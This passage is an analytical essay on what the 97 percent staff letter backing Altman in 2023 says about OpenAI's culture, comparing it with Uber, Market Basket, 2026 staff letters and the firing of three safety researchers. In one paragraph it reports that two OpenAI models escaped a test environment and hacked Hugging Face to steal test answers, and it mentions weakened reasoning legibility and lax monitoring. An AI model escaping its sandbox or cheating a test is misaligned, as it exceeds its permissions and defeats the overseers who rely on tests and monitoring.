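Market Basket's board fired Demoulas again in 2025. By then his three sisters, who had helped him buy out their cousins, held most of the voting power and had brought in independent directors. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of Laster's ruling, says the directors had learned that his lieutenants were pressing employees to "choose sides". Demoulas had also approved a $15 million bonus for staff, tied to the 2014 boycott, without telling the board. The directors suspended him and several of his managers and commissioned an investigation before firing him. In April 2026 Laster ruled that the directors had acted in good faith.

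This time there was no revolt on the scale of 2014, as Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas' ousting was valid, judge rules* noted. One explanation is that employees had less to fear. In 2014 they expected the company to be sold, whereas the board that beat Demoulas in court promised to keep it in the family and continue profit sharing. If so, many of the 2014 protesters may have been defending their jobs and benefits more than Demoulas, much as Campbell said she had signed to keep OpenAI together. But the directors had also suspended the likely organisers in advance and barred them from the premises, which alone may have prevented a revolt.

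The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that focuses on workers, had seen a weakness in the original victory. Its *What's Lost in the Market Basket Stories* argued in 2014 for higher minimum wages and stronger labour laws, so that decent conditions would not depend on having a generous boss. When conditions depend on the boss, staff have good reason to fight for him whatever else is wrong with the company.

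### How does OpenAI compare?

| | Uber, 2017 | Market Basket, 2014 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known support | Nearly 10% of staff in 12 hours | Nearly every store director in 2013; no count of all staff | 97% of staff in a day |
| Money at stake | Equity in a private company | Wages, bonuses and profit sharing | PPUs and a tender offer |
| Risk taken | Small; the press did not get the names | Six weeks without pay; the board fired eight managers | A threat to resign, with jobs on offer elsewhere |
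| Outside evidence on culture | 215 claims, more than 20 firings, Holder's recommendations | Federal safety citations; a court ruling on how he treated his board | No published review of the culture |

OpenAI had by far the highest signature rate, but its staff also had unusually large sums at stake and risked much less than the workers at Market Basket. The most important difference is in the bottom row. At the other two companies, people with legal powers or access to internal records investigated specific failings and published at least some of their conclusions. Nobody has done this for how OpenAI's teams handle risk and dissent.

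We can't estimate from two cases how often staff defend a leader whose company has serious problems. Kalanick and Demoulas are well documented partly because their companies were in trouble, and a sound company that wrongly dismissed a good chief executive might have attracted no investigators. The cases do show that staff can want a leader back, and even give up six weeks' wages to support him, when the company's culture is unhealthy.

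### OpenAI a week later

The first reports of unease at OpenAI appeared about a week after Altman's return. In *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman’s return*, Matsakis and Albergotti quote a senior employee who was pleased to have Altman back but said employees were "still in the dark about a lot of things". The employee said staff had heard repeatedly that the dispute was not about AI safety, but nobody had told them what it was about.

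Some employees also began asking rival companies about jobs, even after it was clear that Altman would return, and the AI developer Cohere received several such inquiries. The reporters relied on anonymous sources and gave no total, so the group may have been small, and some people may just have been exhausted by the previous week. But the senior employee's remark is useful because it shows that someone could be glad to have Altman back without knowing whether the board's complaint was justified, which the signature rate cannot show.

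### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal to return, Altman agreed to an independent investigation into the events around his removal, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the outcome and gave Altman back his seat on the board. The company published a summary of the conclusions but no full report, so outsiders can't read what witnesses told the lawyers or check how the lawyers weighed it.

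WilmerHale found a breakdown of trust but no conduct that mandated Altman's removal. That leaves open whether the board had good grounds to remove him, because a board can have good grounds to remove someone it isn't obliged to remove. In the Market Basket case, as Goodwin points out, Laster accepted that directors could dismiss a chief executive with an excellent financial record because he resisted oversight, and he did not ask whether they had been forced to.

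The two law firms also had different tasks. Uber asked Holder's team to examine its workplace, while OpenAI's board asked WilmerHale to review a dismissal. When Taylor answered Toner in May 2024, he cited both WilmerHale's review and the staff letter. The lawyers had investigated a dispute between a chief executive and his directors, and the staff who signed the letter had asked for a particular outcome to it. Neither group had been asked how managers treated researchers who brought them bad news.

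### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which for some of them was most of what they owned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise.

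These agreements are the best evidence that OpenAI had a problem with dissent before the November 2023 letter. They were in use months before staff signed it, and as evidence they don't depend on anyone's memory or the word of a fired director. OpenAI used them to threaten people's savings if they criticised the company, which shows that it did not welcome candour, at least from those who left.

OpenAI's exit agreements are less informative about people who stay. A researcher could have argued freely with her manager every day and first seen the agreement when she resigned. Many companies ask departing employees not to disparage them, usually in exchange for severance pay, but OpenAI differed by threatening money that people had already earned.

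Most of the 747 signers probably knew nothing about this. OpenAI presented the terms to people when they left, and anyone who accepted them also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. A current employee who asked a former colleague what they thought of the company might have heard only praise or gotten no answer. The signers can't be blamed for not knowing about a practice that kept former staff quiet, but their signatures aren't evidence against it.

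### Departures and closed teams

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left the same month, warning that technology companies can disempower their critics by sowing "division among those raising concerns". *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) also mentions reports that OpenAI had not given the superalignment team the computing power it had promised. These reports support Aschenbrenner's account.

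Goldman found it hard to imagine that these exits were unrelated to the tone Altman set, although she acknowledged that his direct role in them was unclear. But she also reported that Krueger had named several kinds of policy work that were continuing, and that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety. Kokotajlo's much lower count of about 16 people, down from roughly 30, covered only those working on AGI safety.

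OpenAI broke up the superalignment team in May, soon after its leaders resigned. Later that year it told Campbell that it would also dissolve her group, the AGI readiness team. The team studied the risks of very capable AI, especially the risk that a few companies would control most of it. Piedmont Exedra reports that, according to her testimony, members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She told the jury that the company would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

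A company can close a team and continue its work by moving specialists into other groups. The closures also came six months or more after the letter, so they may show that OpenAI changed later, rather than that its culture was already poor when staff signed. Campbell described a slower change, testifying that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products over the years she worked there.

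That change also affected who signed. Goldman wrote that hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had tended to come from AI research or safety. A salesperson hired in the summer of 2023 might never have had a safety concern to raise. She could enjoy her job and sign in good faith without knowing how managers treated people who did raise concerns.

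If about 30 of OpenAI's 770 employees worked on AGI safety, they made up less than 4 percent of the staff. Suppose managers had ignored warnings from all 30, and every other employee was happy. If everyone had answered a survey honestly, 96 percent would still have said they were satisfied. For people outside the company, the experience of those 30 could matter more than that of the other 740, because the 30 were responsible for noticing when a system might be dangerous.

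### McCauley's testimony

In the deposition jurors watched at Musk's trial, McCauley also described "buckets of concerns" about Altman that had been brought to the old board: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors were also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" his dishonest behaviour. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) gives the phrase as a "toxic culture of lying".

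The claim that others copied Altman is the most serious one for judging the company's culture. Misleading a few executives would be a fault in him and in his relations with them, but if others had learned from him that misleading colleagues was acceptable, it had become a company norm and could have affected people who never met him.

McCauley's account was also second-hand. She had been a director for five years but did not work at OpenAI, so she had little chance to watch its teams herself. Murati's testimony supports the part about senior leaders, since she also said that Altman had deceived people. Neither her testimony nor the published accounts of McCauley's deposition identify ordinary employees who copied his behavior.

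No court has settled the matter either. Laster ruled on whom to believe after hearing six witnesses in person and reading the depositions of five more, but the jury in Musk's case decided only that he had sued too late. Another of Musk's witnesses, the law professor David Schizer, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was needed. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and Sutskever had already said in his deposition that he was no longer sure of what he had written about that review.

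### What could the signers have known?

These later disclosures are evidence against citing the letter as proof of a healthy culture. The exit agreements already existed when 97 percent of the staff signed, and outsiders could not have inferred them from the signature rate. The disclosures don't prove the signers wrong, because the signers never wrote that OpenAI handled dissent well.

Altman's defenders can reply that people with first-hand knowledge mostly stayed. Only about 6 percent of the signers on the published list left in the ten months to September 2024. Even Market Basket, known for keeping its workers, lost 5 percent of its full-time store staff in a normal year. If most OpenAI employees had been miserable there, more of them would probably have left, especially as rivals were eager to hire them.

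But anyone who left would have lost their unvested PPUs, so even employees who distrusted Altman had a strong financial reason to stay, just as they had to sign. Staying, like signing, is therefore doubtful evidence that they trusted him. Staying is better evidence that daily life at OpenAI was tolerable than that people could safely object to its decisions.

The letter may also have changed the culture it is supposed to describe. After the revolt at Market Basket, Demoulas resumed running the company as its only boss. At trial, he could not think of anything he had wanted that the directors voted against in the years after his return. OpenAI's new directors were more independent at first, since they kept Altman off the board until WilmerHale had finished its review. Still, everyone at OpenAI had now seen that trying to remove him could lead nearly all the staff to leave, so an employee with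 doubts about him had less reason to think that telling the board would help.

Superalignment researchers would have noticed if they were already not getting the computing power they had been promised, which may help explain why so few of them signed early. The policy researchers signed quickly, but a similar proportion of them later left. They may have learned only after the letter what the superalignment researchers already suspected.

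## What do the staff letters of 2026 add?

In 2026, employees of OpenAI and its rivals signed two public letters about the use and control of AI. Neither letter was about who should run OpenAI, and both allowed anonymous signatures. They give some idea of how many OpenAI employees will sign a public statement when the company's survival doesn't seem to depend on it. That autumn, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, which gave staff another occasion to speak up together.

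### The letter on military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow wider use of its AI models. Anthropic would not let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company could not comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

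Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and keep refusing the same two uses. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes their reason for collecting names. They accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

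The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google in an early report. By 28 February there were 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog post with a screenshot of the letter's website. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, so roughly 2 percent of them had signed. Fortune (2026) reported that the total later reached nearly 900. The organisers had confirmed that the signers were current employees but let them hide their names from the public.

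Altman had said earlier that week that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would not allow its models in autonomous weapons. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying a report in The Atlantic, he was already negotiating his own deal with the Pentagon and announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The letter probably came before that announcement, because Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures while the Pentagon was still negotiating with OpenAI. Hvylya places the letter after the announcement.

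An OpenAI employee who signed before the deal was asking Altman to stick to a position he had just taken in public, while one who signed afterwards was closer to criticising him. The 93 names probably include both, and the published counts don't separate them.

At least one person did more than sign a letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Some Google and OpenAI employees also backed Anthropic in a court filing, in a personal capacity.

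### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* printed the full text.

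The letter followed a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the platform to steal the answers to a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

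*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on launch day, with 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later grew to 1,386. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), the October letter by the three dismissed researchers, gives a figure of 394 for OpenAI.

On launch day, 267 of the signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Preference falsification could explain any signature on the November 2023 letter, but it is an unlikely explanation for these anonymous ones, because anonymous signers get no credit from colleagues or managers.

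Neither Nolan nor The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named the organisers or explained how they verified signers. One OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred to list him as Roon. By his account, they knew the real name behind at least one pseudonym.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement when it came out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the next day he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The website listed prominent people first, and on launch day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was second and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, was fifth. An OpenAI researcher who saw the list that day had little reason to fear that signing would annoy her managers, although people who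 signed before the launch may not have known that the company would endorse the statement.

The many signers held different views on slowing or stopping AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that had to slow down for humanity to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy was not in favour of stopping, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Mowshowitz thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous and approved, because the ambiguity let people with different views sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording understated the danger.

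The list also included people who had responded differently to the crisis of November 2023. Pachocki had resigned when the board dismissed Altman, and John Schulman had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Jan Leike had publicly called for the board to resign but, by Aschenbrenner's account, had not signed that letter. Pachocki's signature in 2026 is a reason not to assume that Altman's strongest supporters didn't care about the risks of AI.

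### Nine percent against 97

The 394 signers from OpenAI were about 9 percent of a workforce of 4,500, compared with 97 percent for the November 2023 letter.

| | November 2023 letter | Letter on military use | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI signers | 747 | 93 by 28 February 2026 | 394 by October 2026 |
| Approximate staff | 770 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Signature rate | 97% | 2% | 9% |
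| Request made to | OpenAI's board | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Anonymous signing | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's leaders | Many senior executives signed | Altman backed similar limits, then made his own deal | The company endorsed it |

The 9 percent could be too high, because the headcount used to calculate it may have been out of date. The Information's organisation chart, *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), gave the headcount as roughly 4,500 in mid-July, but Fortune (2026) had relayed the same figure in March, along with a plan to reach about 8,000. With 8,000 employees, the rate would have been 5 percent.

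Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprinted, found 10,473 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their employer on launch day. That count would lower the rate to about 4 percent, but LinkedIn users enter their own employer, and some may be contractors or former staff who haven't updated their profiles. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading labs.

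Whichever headcount is right, the rate was far below that of 2023. But the 91 percent of OpenAI's staff who didn't sign the 2026 statement did not necessarily oppose it. Suppose half of the staff heard about it in time to sign. If 90 percent of those people agreed with it and one in five of them signed, the signature rate would be 9 percent. It would also be 9 percent if only 30 percent agreed and three in five of them signed.

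Far fewer people had a pressing reason to sign in 2026 than in November 2023, when the board could have settled Altman's future within hours and colleagues were directly asking each other to sign. The Pacing statement had no deadline, so an employee who agreed with it could put off signing and forget. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so many of the others may never have received a personal request.

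The number of people who signed after publication fits this difference in urgency. About 240 people, nearly a third of the signers, joined the 2023 letter within a day of its appearance in the news. OpenAI's total on the Pacing statement grew by only 64 between launch day and October, or 16 percent of the final number, although the debate about slowing down had become much louder by then. If the website was still accepting names throughout, publicity and the signatures of senior managers were not enough to lead many more employees to sign.

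Financial incentives were different too. In 2023 many employees expected to lose a share sale, and perhaps most of their equity, if Altman stayed away. In 2026 nobody's shares depended on whether 300 or 400 OpenAI employees signed a statement to the US government. The Next Web reported that some critics suspected the big labs of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors, but said nobody had proven this motive. A tool for slowing AI could reduce the growth that OpenAI's investors were paying for, so an employee thinking only of her equity had no obvious reason to sign.

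Not signing was also much less conspicuous when 9 percent of colleagues had signed than when 97 percent had. In Granovetter's terms, the number of signers never reached the threshold of an employee who would have joined only after half the company had signed.

The two rates also describe mostly different people. Even if all 770 employees from November 2023 had stayed, 83 percent of a workforce of 4,500 would have joined since then, so the fall from 97 to 9 percent can't show that the original staff changed their minds.

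The comparison still helps in judging the November 2023 letter, because it counts against the idea that OpenAI's employees will sign whatever their managers support. Pachocki and Chen signed the Pacing statement and the company endorsed it, yet most staff did not sign. Getting nearly everyone to sign in 2023 took something more, such as strong feelings about Altman, fear for the company, money or direct pressure from colleagues. We can't tell from the 2026 figures which of these mattered most, since all of them were weaker or absent that year.

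### Signatures at other labs

The Pacing statement had strong support from the top at Anthropic, where Amodei and several other founders signed it. By Trask's figures, which are based on LinkedIn, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8 percent) had signed by the evening of launch day, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI.

Even with the chief executive's name near the top, about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign on the first day. A larger share signed than at OpenAI, which could mean that Anthropic's staff were more worried about the speed of AI development. That would be unsurprising, since researchers founded the lab partly over such worries. The difference could also mean that more of them wanted to follow their boss.

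Trask's 1.9 percent rate for Google is harder to interpret. He used a combined headcount of 10,219 for Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, but the signers included people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security officer in its cloud business. His figure therefore isn't a signature rate for DeepMind's researchers.

The 62 signers from Meta are better evidence of willingness to disagree. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg said rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta employees could not have been signing to please Zuckerberg, although Zhao's support may have reassured them.

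Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was missing from the list. Its absence is weak evidence about either its staff or Musk. By September, Musk was calling for a slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. xAI's employees may have disagreed with the statement in July, been afraid to sign, or not known the organisers.

During the dispute over military use, more than 100 of Google's AI employees had also written to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking him to adopt Anthropic's limits, The Decoder reported. Dean had already supported Anthropic's position. Separately, groups of workers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft published a letter urging their executives to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose more about contracts with immigration agencies.

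None of these statements asked a board to keep or reinstate a chief executive. They help show how often staff at AI labs sign letters about policy, but not whether a 97 percent signing rate would be unusual at a lab whose leader had just lost his job.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what the models are planning. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on formal arguments that its models are safe, and had signed Pacing the Frontier.

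The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had been using disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. About a week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

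The researchers deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential material with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies being the source. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him over his communication with METR, but had not said which messages were the problem. He added that talking to METR "was my job".

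Wang said OpenAI had given her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, and that Signal was not an approved channel but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

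In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the three were dismissed for raising safety concerns, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that reason.

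Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The company may have legitimate reasons for keeping this private, such as protecting model designs or respecting employment law. But it says the policies were clear, while the researchers say it was still working out the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

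In their letter of 8 October, the three also claimed that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. Suppose an engineer talks to METR every week. She knows that Korbak did the same and that OpenAI fired him over how he did it, but not which of his messages OpenAI objected to. The safest thing for her is to tell METR less about everything, including problems that OpenAI would want it to know about.

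The evidence that this has happened is still thin. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He gave no names or numbers, and he has an interest in showing that his dismissal did harm. OpenAI wrote that safety debates happened there every day and were often highly critical.

The researchers' descriptions of OpenAI before October support that reply. They wrote that they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" and had been encouraged to consult outside experts. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so, and Balesni had publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent. Mowshowitz quotes both posts. The three had a reason to praise the old culture, since they were asking the company to preserve it, but their testimony is unusually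 favourable for people OpenAI had just fired.

Other reports describe how executives responded to some employees' warnings. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, which cites the New York Times.

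If the report is accurate, employees could speak freely, but executives could still set their warnings aside. Both are part of a lab's culture, and we can learn little about either from a letter about Altman's job or a request to the government.

### Current employees' public silence

Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand, writing that OpenAI would otherwise push out others in the same way. The three researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which dozens of employees had posted in support of Altman in November 2023.

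Mowshowitz observed soon afterwards that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly. No collective statement by current employees about the dismissals had become public by the end of October.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) described an internal debate among OpenAI's staff. A research leader had sent them a memo about the letter, and the researchers themselves complained of rumours. An employee could have questioned the decision forcefully on Slack without anyone outside hearing about it.

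Public silence is consistent with the claim of a chilling effect, since frightened employees would avoid posting. But employees could also have stayed silent because they trusted the investigation or felt they knew too little to take sides. Most of the company's several thousand employees had probably never worked with the three.

The contrast with 2023 is still striking because both disputes began with a barely explained dismissal. In November 2023 the board gave one sentence of explanation for dismissing Altman, and the signers demanded that the board resign over how it had handled the dismissal. In October 2026 OpenAI said only slightly more about why it had dismissed the three researchers, but no public revolt followed. If a barely explained dismissal had been enough to produce the 2023 letter, we might have expected at least a small protest in 2026.

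There are ordinary reasons why staff didn't write a similar letter for these three researchers. Companies rarely explain why they dismiss individual employees, and OpenAI could carry on without the three, whereas in 2023 many people thought it might collapse. Most of the 2026 staff had also joined after the 2023 revolt. But someone who reads the 747 signatures as a general demand for fair process should explain why that demand was so much quieter when the people dismissed were researchers.

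Treating the silence as approval of the dismissals would be equally unfair. Staff who opposed the company might have risked their jobs by speaking out, and its supporters had little reason to publish a letter of support. Signing Pacing the Frontier in July had been much safer because OpenAI endorsed it.

OpenAI's dealings with outside auditors give some indication of what has changed. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. Later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The work continued, but that doesn't show whether employees felt able to speak frankly to the auditors. Wang worried that they wouldn't, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over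 Signal chats*.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say what the three had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November 2026, along with a promise from Altman not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

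## How much weight can a signature rate bear, and what would measure opinion better?

We can't read OpenAI employees' opinions directly from their public silence in October 2026, or from the 747 signatures on the November 2023 letter. People who cite the letter may mean that most of the staff wanted Altman back, that they trusted him, that they thought OpenAI's culture was sound, or that the culture really was sound. The letter supports these claims to very different degrees.

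A signature bears most directly on whether someone wanted Altman back, because the letter demanded his return. The people who really wanted it would be a minority of the staff only if more than 48 percent of the signatures were insincere. Signing did not necessarily mean trusting Altman, since Sutskever signed although he believed that Altman had lied to colleagues. An employee could also trust Altman and still have a low opinion of the culture, for example because she thought her own manager buried bad news. Even if the whole staff thought the culture was sound, they could have been wrong, since most of them had probably never heard of the exit agreements.

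### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. We can use it to work out how far the letter should change someone's mind about OpenAI's culture.

Suppose there are 200 AI labs, 100 with a sound culture and 100 with a poor one. Each lab's board dismisses a popular chief executive with barely any explanation. Nearly all the staff sign a letter demanding his return at 90 of the sound labs and 70 of the poor ones. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

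Someone who knows nothing else about a lab should put the chance that its culture is sound at 50 percent. Learning that its staff wrote such a letter should raise that to 56 percent, because 90 of the 160 letters came from sound labs. If staff had instead written the letter at only 60 of the sound labs and 10 of the poor ones, 60 of the 70 letters would have come from sound labs, and the estimate should rise to 86 percent.

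The likelihood ratio is about 1.3 in the weaker case (90 divided by 70) and 6 in the stronger one (60 divided by 10). Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so even odds become 1.3 to 1 or 6 to 1. In the weaker case, someone who was already 80 percent sure that the culture was sound would move only to 84 percent. More of the sound labs produce a letter in that case, but the letter is weaker evidence because the poor labs produce one nearly as often.

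So we need to know how readily the staff of a badly run lab would have signed. Much of what we know about OpenAI in November 2023 suggests they would have signed very readily. Employees' PPUs would have lost their value in a collapse whether or not managers welcomed warnings. Staff at either kind of lab would also have resented a one-sentence explanation and feared losing their colleagues to Microsoft. These motives favour the weaker case, because they give people at a poor lab nearly as much reason to sign as people at a sound one.

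The visible list of names may have added more signatures at a poor lab than at a sound one, since people who expect retaliation have more reason to fear that their names will be missed. If that effect were strong enough, the letter would be slight evidence against the lab's culture. For example, if there were equal numbers of sound and poor labs, and letters appeared at 80 of the sound ones and 85 of the poor ones, a letter would lower the probability that a lab is sound from 50 percent to 48 percent.

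Some evidence points the other way. Three senior researchers resigned over Altman's dismissal before there was a letter to sign, and in 2026 about nine in ten OpenAI employees did not sign a company-endorsed statement. Employees who hated working at OpenAI could also have let the board win or accepted an offer from a rival. A letter signed by 97 percent of staff would therefore have been unlikely at a lab that made nearly everyone miserable.

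A culture can be poor in other ways, though. Suppose 20 of the 100 poor labs make nearly everyone miserable, while the other 80 are pleasant places to work where managers brush aside the few people who warn about risks. The 70 letters from poor labs might then divide as follows.

| Kind of lab | Labs | Labs with a letter | Probability before the letter | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
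| Sound culture | 100 | 90 | 50% | 56% |
| Miserable for nearly everyone | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Pleasant, but dismissive of warnings | 80 | 68 | 40% | 43% |

The letter makes it very unlikely that everyone at the lab is miserable. It also slightly raises the chance that the lab is pleasant but dismisses warnings, because staff at such a lab would sign almost as often as staff at a sound one. The letter is therefore good evidence against the claim that most people hated working at OpenAI, but hardly any evidence against Leike's claim that safety had taken a back seat to products.

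A ratio of 6 would be more plausible for a letter in which anonymous signers with no money at stake stated that managers took warnings seriously.

### Do subgroups tell us more than the total?

When about 700 people had signed the November 2023 letter, a commenter in an online discussion checked it for the names of the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Five had signed. One of the others had already left the company, so the signature rate was 5 of 9, or 56 percent, compared with about 90 percent for the whole staff.

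This apparently large difference depends on which copy of the list the commenter checked. The total of 700 suggests it was the copy with 702 names. But totals were higher than the number of published names all day, and the copy with 505 names had been circulating since the morning. The commenter gave the company-wide total without saying where the names came from.

If each of the nine authors had a 90 percent chance of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance of finding five or fewer would be less than 1 percent. On the first published list, which had about 66 percent of the staff, the chance would be about 38 percent. The same count would therefore be a clear sign that these researchers held back if the signature rate was 90 percent, but not unusual if it was 66 percent.

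Even on the longer list, there are reasons for caution. A single misread name would matter, because the chance of finding six or fewer signers is 5 percent. Someone who checked 20 groups of nine people would have about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one group with so few signers. Co-authors also talk to each other, so one person's doubts could keep several of them from signing.

The four missing authors may also have signed later, since most people missing from either copy had signed by the end of the day.

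A proper comparison between teams would still be more informative than the company-wide rate. Suppose that only 46 percent of the 30 or so people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had signed, compared with 92 percent of other staff. The company-wide rate would have been 90 percent, and nobody could have detected the difference from that figure alone. Yet those 30 or so people were among the most likely to have warned a manager about a dangerous model and seen what happened next.

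The count of nine authors fits PatrickLV's observation that much of the superalignment team was missing from the early list. The two groups may overlap, though, since interpretability researchers could have belonged to that team. A low signature rate among safety researchers also doesn't necessarily mean they backed the board, as Aschenbrenner's refusal showed.

### Secret ballots

In a secret ballot, everyone votes once, nobody can see how anyone else voted, and the organisers announce no totals until voting closes. An employee who opposed Altman's return could have voted against it without colleagues noticing a name missing from the letter. Employees also could not have waited until enough colleagues had signed, so the chain of signatures in Granovetter's threshold model could not have started.

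A ballot can also let employees rank several outcomes. Suppose that 300 of OpenAI's 770 employees most wanted Altman back, 400 preferred a new chief executive but wanted Altman more than a collapse, and 70 wanted him gone even if the company collapsed. Everyone except those 70 might have signed the letter, giving a signature rate of 91 percent. In a ranked ballot, only 39 percent would have put Altman first.

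A secret ballot would have been a good test of whether the staff wanted Altman back, and of how much the public list had inflated the number who said so. To learn whether they trusted him or thought the culture was sound, someone would have had to ask them those questions directly, because a secret vote would still have reflected their financial interests. An employee with $1 million in vested PPUs would want the company to survive just as much when voting secretly as when signing a shared document.

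### Surveys run by outsiders

Employees have good reason to doubt that a survey run by their employer is anonymous. In a company of 770 people, a respondent's team, job and start date may identify her even if she doesn't give her name. OpenAI staff have had more reason to doubt it since the company's security team asked the three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 to unlock their personal phones.

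An outside organisation can keep survey answers from the employer, but it has to verify that respondents are employees. The simplest solution is for the company to send every employee a single-use link to a survey whose answers only the outside organisation can see. The organisation would then also know what share of staff had replied. This requires the company's cooperation, which a company with something to hide is the least likely to give.

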